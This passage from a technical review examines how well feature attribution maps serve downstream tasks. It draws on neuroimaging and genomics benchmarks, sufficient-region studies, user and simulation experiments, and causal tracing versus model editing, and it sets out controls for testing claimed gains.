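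They also showed the problem in a real recording from 59 electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes. They extracted five components of the alpha rhythm and looked for the single source in the brain that best explained each one. The signal from the best source had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.56 with the raw weights, and the sources were all at the surface of the brain. When they converted the weights into activation patterns, which map where the signal is, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.98, and the sources were in regions already known for such rhythms. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a 2026 study, uses the same conversion, which applies only to linear models.

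Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used brain scans from about 45,000 people to build a test of deep networks' attribution maps with a known answer. They took a measurement of one region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, and subtracted the part they could predict from measurements elsewhere in the brain. They then trained a network to predict the remainder from the whole scan. Erasing the region from the scans made the predictions nearly worthless, so a good map should highlight that region.

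On the brain scans, Grad-CAM often missed the region, and LRP with its usual settings also highlighted large areas far outside it. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. On ordinary photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM did better than SmoothGrad. Gradient times input, the simplest form of LRP, did well on the brain scans, so Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP's usual settings caused its errors there, because developers had tuned them on photographs.

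They treat everything highlighted outside the region as an error, which may be too strict. Suppose the caudate is small partly because the whole brain has shrunk with age. To predict the rest of the caudate's shrinkage, a network might have to estimate the general shrinkage from other regions and subtract it, so those regions would be suppressors. Erasing the caudate wouldn't reveal this, because the other regions can't predict the rest on their own. Erasing the other regions would be a better check. However, SmoothGrad's maps suggest that the networks depended little on other regions, so the objection probably doesn't change the ranking.

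*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) added artificial lesions to real brain scans and found that the better a network classified the scans, the better its maps located the lesions.

### Why DNA is the easier case

It is harder to know what a network's response means after erasing part of a brain scan than after replacing one base in a genetic sequence with another. The erased scan is unlike any real brain, while the new sequence could exist, and often does in some person or animal.

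Motifs also recur many thousands of times in different surroundings, so random errors in the scores tend to average out. Averaging over many brain scans helps less if the errors are systematic. LRP tends to highlight high-contrast structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles, which are in nearly the same place in everyone. Genomic experiments have systematic errors too, but BPNet receives data from a control experiment so that it doesn't learn them.

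Geneticists can compare a new motif with large catalogues of known ones. This check is becoming less independent, because *JASPAR 2026*, a standard catalogue, now includes 353 motifs for 240 human transcription factors that its curators obtained with BPNet, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. The curators limited the circularity by requiring support from test-tube experiments.

The largest advantage is that a laboratory can test a map by editing the DNA. If BPNet had used the Sox2 motif only to cancel noise in the data, changing two of its bases would not have affected the binding of either protein. A brain researcher can rarely run a comparable test on a heatmap of a healthy volunteer.

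## Why can the region a task needs differ from the model's own evidence?

A segmenter needs a whole object, a cropping program needs the detail a question is about, and a geneticist needs the bases that a protein attaches to. None of these has to be the part of the input that decides the model's output. It helps to keep two regions apart:

- The sufficient region is the smallest part of the input that preserves the model's output when a program masks everything else.
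- The task region is the part that most improves the result of the downstream task.

Suppose a bird fills 100 of the 400 patches in a photograph and has a numbered ring on one leg. The 12 patches on its head are enough to keep a classifier 95% confident that it is a bird. (The numbers are invented.)

| Patches kept | Classifier's confidence in "bird" | IoU with the bird | Contains the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
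| Head (12) | 95% | 12/100 = 0.12 | no |
| Whole bird (100) | 97% | 100/100 = 1.00 | yes |
| Leg with ring (2) | 5% | 2/100 = 0.02 | yes |

A map that marks the head is good at showing which evidence is sufficient for the model's prediction. However, it is a very poor outline of the object, and a program that has to read the ring cannot use it.

### What a sufficient region does and doesn't establish

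*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) formally defines a set of pixels as sufficient if the classification stays the same when only those pixels are visible. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. A minimal set need not be the smallest sufficient set in the picture. The 12 head patches could be minimal even if 9 patches on the wing were also sufficient.

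Adding a margin around a sufficient region, as a cropping program might, can change the classifier's label. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) shows a region that a classifier labels "ladybug". With 20 more pixels from the same photograph, the label becomes "adolescent newt".

Sufficiency also doesn't prove that the model used the region when it had the whole picture. The head alone may be enough even if the model mostly used the wings when they were visible. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion scores don't measure whether the model processes an altered input through the same internal steps as the original.

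### How the regions come apart

The simplest cause is that part of the region can be enough for the model when the task needs all of it. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for small combinations that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. For 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) searched by pixel, repeatedly masking those that seemed to matter least. On average, a classifier remained at least 90% confident with about 9% of an ImageNet picture's pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, less than 5% of the pixels kept the confidence at 99%.

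The model's evidence can also be broader than a task needs. In the sign-language classifier studied by Ahmed and Syfullah, Grad-CAM++ gave compact maps of the fingers, while Grad-CAM marked the whole hand and some of its surroundings. The compact maps might suit a program that outlines fingers. But the network's confidence fell by 97.4% on average when it received only the regions they marked, so the Grad-CAM maps better described the evidence it used.

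Another cause is redundant evidence. Shitole and colleagues show an image of a goldfinch in which any one of three regions is enough for a confident classification. They report an average of nearly two non-overlapping sufficient regions per image, but another of their tables gives only one for 79% of images, which implies an average closer to 1.2. Redundancy matters when a program has to remove information. If a patient's name appears in two corners of a scan, an anonymising program has to cover both, because either one is enough to identify the patient.

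When a model relies on a shortcut, its evidence may lie outside the object. In one of Carter and colleagues' examples, the sufficient pixels for "pizza" were mostly on the plate and the table. An auditor would want to know this, but a program that outlines pizzas needs the pizza pixels that the map leaves out.

Suppressors have a similar effect, although the model may be working well. Suppose a program grades tomatoes by redness, and the lamp adds 2 to every reading. The tomato reads 7 and the white wall behind it reads 2, so the program subtracts to get the correct value, 5. The program's evidence includes the wall, which a robot picking the tomato doesn't need.

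The next program may also have different abilities from the model, or work at a different resolution. A classifier that shrinks a photograph from 4,480 to 224 pixels across can still recognise a bird, but a ring 60 pixels wide shrinks to 3, too few to read. Carter and colleagues found that the pixels one model relies on can be much less useful to other models or to people. They kept only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture that mattered most to one ResNet-18, and that network still classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly. Three other networks, including another ResNet-18 trained in the same way, classified only 26% to 29% correctly. Four people who saw such fragments from several networks averaged 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

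New networks trained on these fragments did much better, with about 95% accuracy, compared with 51% for networks trained on random pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns. But part of the accuracy may come from how they selected the pixels. They chose them according to the first network's answer and set the rest to zero, so the arrangement of the remaining pixels could reveal the class, as the shape of the blanked area could in ROAR.

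Finally, a later stage can correct a map's errors. SAM2 can often outline a whole object from a few points, so a map that highlights the bird's head works as well as one that highlights its wing. But if a point falls on the branch, SAM2 could accurately outline the branch instead of the bird. In the cropping experiments, a second run with an enlarged view could also correct a wrong first answer.

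### Do faithfulness scores predict what helps people?

If these causes are common, a method's score on a deletion test may be a poor guide to its value for a particular job. The largest test of this, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), used people rather than programs, recruiting 1,150 participants online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some also had attribution maps while studying, but nobody had maps during the tests.

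In the three scenarios, one classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another told apart two families of leaves with similar shapes, and the third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (what stands out in the picture, without the model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
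| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps helped with the wolves and the leaves, but not with the foxes. Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the wolves but one of the less useful ones for the leaves. Deletion scores didn't predict usefulness, and any relationship was slightly negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that two other faithfulness scores, including the insertion score, predicted usefulness no better.

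Colin and colleagues found that the visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor. If a map marks the ears of both foxes, people learn where the classifier's evidence is but not which property of the ears matters.

With only six methods in each scenario, a modest relationship would be hard to detect. The result is also stronger evidence against deletion scores than against faithfulness itself. A map has to mark the background to teach people that a classifier recognises wolves by the background, as a faithful map of that classifier should.

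In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay people and 11 experts judged whether a classifier's label for a picture was correct. The correlation between users' accuracy and three scores for how well a heatmap located the object, including IoU, was never above 0.22. These scores measure plausibility, so the study doesn't show whether faithfulness scores would do better. The comparison also used only correctly classified pictures. For these, users' accuracy is the share who accepted the label, and there is no obvious reason why a well-placed heatmap should raise it much.

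Extremal perturbation searches for small regions that give the class the highest score, so its maps are close to sufficient regions. In a test on dog breeds that included pictures altered to fool the classifier, users with these maps were right 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.7% for users who had only the classifier's confidence. A region that is enough for the classifier may leave out what a person needs to recognise a mistake.

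### What happens when the user is a program?

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) replaced the human participants with student models. A teacher model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each student learned to reproduce its answers. Some students also learned which words an attribution method had ranked in the top 10% of each training review. The students had no maps during the test, so they could not read the answer off a map.

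The table compares these gains with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two removal tests for text. The BERT student, a transformer, was trained on 1,000 reviews, and the LSTM student, an older kind of network, on 4,000. Accuracy means agreement with the teacher. The label code is a control that marks the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one.

| Words marked by | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BERT student | LSTM student |
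|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random choice | 0.29 | 0.04 | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| Label code | 0.29 | 0.04 | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 | 93.9% | 78.1% |

LIME was the best method on both removal tests, but it didn't help the BERT student. Pruthi and colleagues say it scored well because it fits its map to texts with words removed, which are much like the inputs in the tests. Across all students and tasks, the rank correlation between the removal tests and usefulness was 0.39, so the tests partly predict usefulness, but not well enough to choose a method by.

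The LSTM results also show why controls matter. LIME raised this student's accuracy by 6.0 points, but random words raised it by 4.7 and the label code by 6.3. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the label code doesn't help, which is true of the BERT student but not of the LSTM. With 8,000 reviews, all of these gains were much smaller. Perhaps the extra task mainly keeps a student with little data from overfitting, like the training on random image regions that worked as well as training on the right ones.

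A language model can also use attribution maps. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. When it predicted Llama-3-8B's answers, naming the sentence with the highest attribution score raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for a random sentence. Naming the highest-scoring word lowered the share by 0.3 points.

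One of their examples shows why single words don't help. In Llama's answer, Arthur Woolf patented a certain steam engine, and the highest-scoring word is "Arthur". It may well be the best single piece of evidence, but the answer given to the predictor already contains it.

The gain from whole sentences may not reflect a better understanding of Llama. The prompts that Hong and Roth print don't include the passage, so a quoted sentence gives the predictor facts as well as an attribution. The gain was also much smaller (3.9 points) with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. When Hong and Roth instead trained student models on the explanations, the results for attributions agreed only weakly with those from the predictor, or disagreed with them.

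These studies suggest testing a map on the task it is meant for. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives a general procedure for this. If the task is to decide whether a model's output would rise if one feature rose, the researchers train a program on many cases, each with the features, the output, the map and the right answer, and then test it on new cases. They repeat this for each attribution method and compare the programs' accuracy. When one method was clearly better than the others for the programs, it was also clearly better for people. The researchers use the procedure to choose which methods to test with people, not to replace those tests, and they still recommend checking that the maps are faithful and stable.

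### Locating a fact and changing it

There is a parallel in language models. To correct a fact in a model, some researchers first located where the model stores it and then edited the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing the location helps with editing, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J stated correctly.

They located facts by causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model in their example continues with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The program then copies the internal state of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the probability comes back:

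tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p clean − p noisy)

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. A large effect means that those layers carry the fact.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They edited various layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

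ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing also added little for other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

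Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, only that it shows where the model carries a fact, when an editor needs to know where a change would work best. Similarly, a map can correctly mark the bird's head and still not help someone who wants to read the ring.

### Should the task decide?

One response is to give up faithfulness as a general goal. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues argue in *Beyond Faithfulness* (2022) that a map must leave out most of what a model does to be readable. They therefore describe methods by nine properties, such as speed, sensitivity to the model's weights and how few features the map marks, and let users choose which ones they need. For example, they would consider guided backpropagation for comparing different inputs to the same model, even though it does badly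 on sensitivity to the weights.

Carter and colleagues' findings support the opposite view. If a classifier recognises pizza by the plate, a faithful map will mark the plate and look wrong. A method designed to produce sensible maps might mark the pizza instead, and users would conclude that the classifier works as intended.

Which view is right depends largely on whether anything other than the map would reveal a mistake. If a program crops badly, its answers get worse, so the developer can judge the map by task performance without knowing why it highlighted that region. An auditor usually has no such measure, because the auditor needs the explanation of the model itself, and if that is wrong, a faulty model may go into use. Debugging falls between these two cases. An engineer can start from an unfaithful map and still find a real fault, provided that a separate test, such as removing the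 suspected feature, confirms it before anyone changes the model.

Judging a map by its task score also has a limit, because the score describes only the test data. A map that always marks the centre will crop holiday photographs quite well but fail on pictures from a security camera. Knowing why a map works helps a developer predict when it will stop working, even if the map doesn't need to be faithful.

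### Controls for a claimed gain

Suppose a program now reads 62% of the rings on birds' legs because it enlarges the region that the classifier's map marks. Without an enlarged region, it reads 40%. To find out where the 22 points come from, the developer can keep everything else the same and replace the map. (These numbers are invented too.)

| How the program chooses the region | Rings read | What it would mean if the classifier's map did no better |
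|---|---|---|
| Random position | 42% | Any enlarged region helps, or the extra processing does |
| Centre of the picture | 55% | The gain comes from how people frame photographs |
| Edge detector | 50% | The gain comes from what stands out in the picture |
| Another model's map | 61% | The gain doesn't depend on this classifier |
| The classifier's own map | 62% | – |
| The true region around the ring | 85% | The map is worse than the correct region, or only as good |

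Choosing the centre accounts for 15 of the 22 points here. The classifier's map does clearly better than the centre alone, so it does contain some information about the individual picture. But another model's map does almost as well, so the result isn't evidence that the map is faithful to this classifier.

The comparison is fair only if every region has the same size and shape. The developer should also draw new random positions for each picture and repeat the test several times, because a single draw can mislead. If random regions give the full gain, the map contributes nothing. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people did slightly worse with a control map made without the model than with no map in two of the three scenarios. A method that beats such a control may therefore be no better than no map, so the developer also needs a run without one.

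Nguyen and colleagues tested a map from another model, trained to find the most prominent object in a picture. On ImageNet pictures, users were right 72.1% of the time with this map, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with neither.

The gain from the true region shows how much a better map could achieve. In the example, the true region adds 45 points, and the classifier's map achieves about half of that gain. If the true region added nothing, the program would be unable to read the ring even when it was enlarged, and improving the map would not help. If the classifier's map did better than the true region, the program might be using something around the ring, such as the bird's species, or the region's position might be revealing the answer. One way to check for the latter, based on Pruthi and colleagues' label code, is to use regions whose position depends only on the classifier's answer and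 see whether the score rises.
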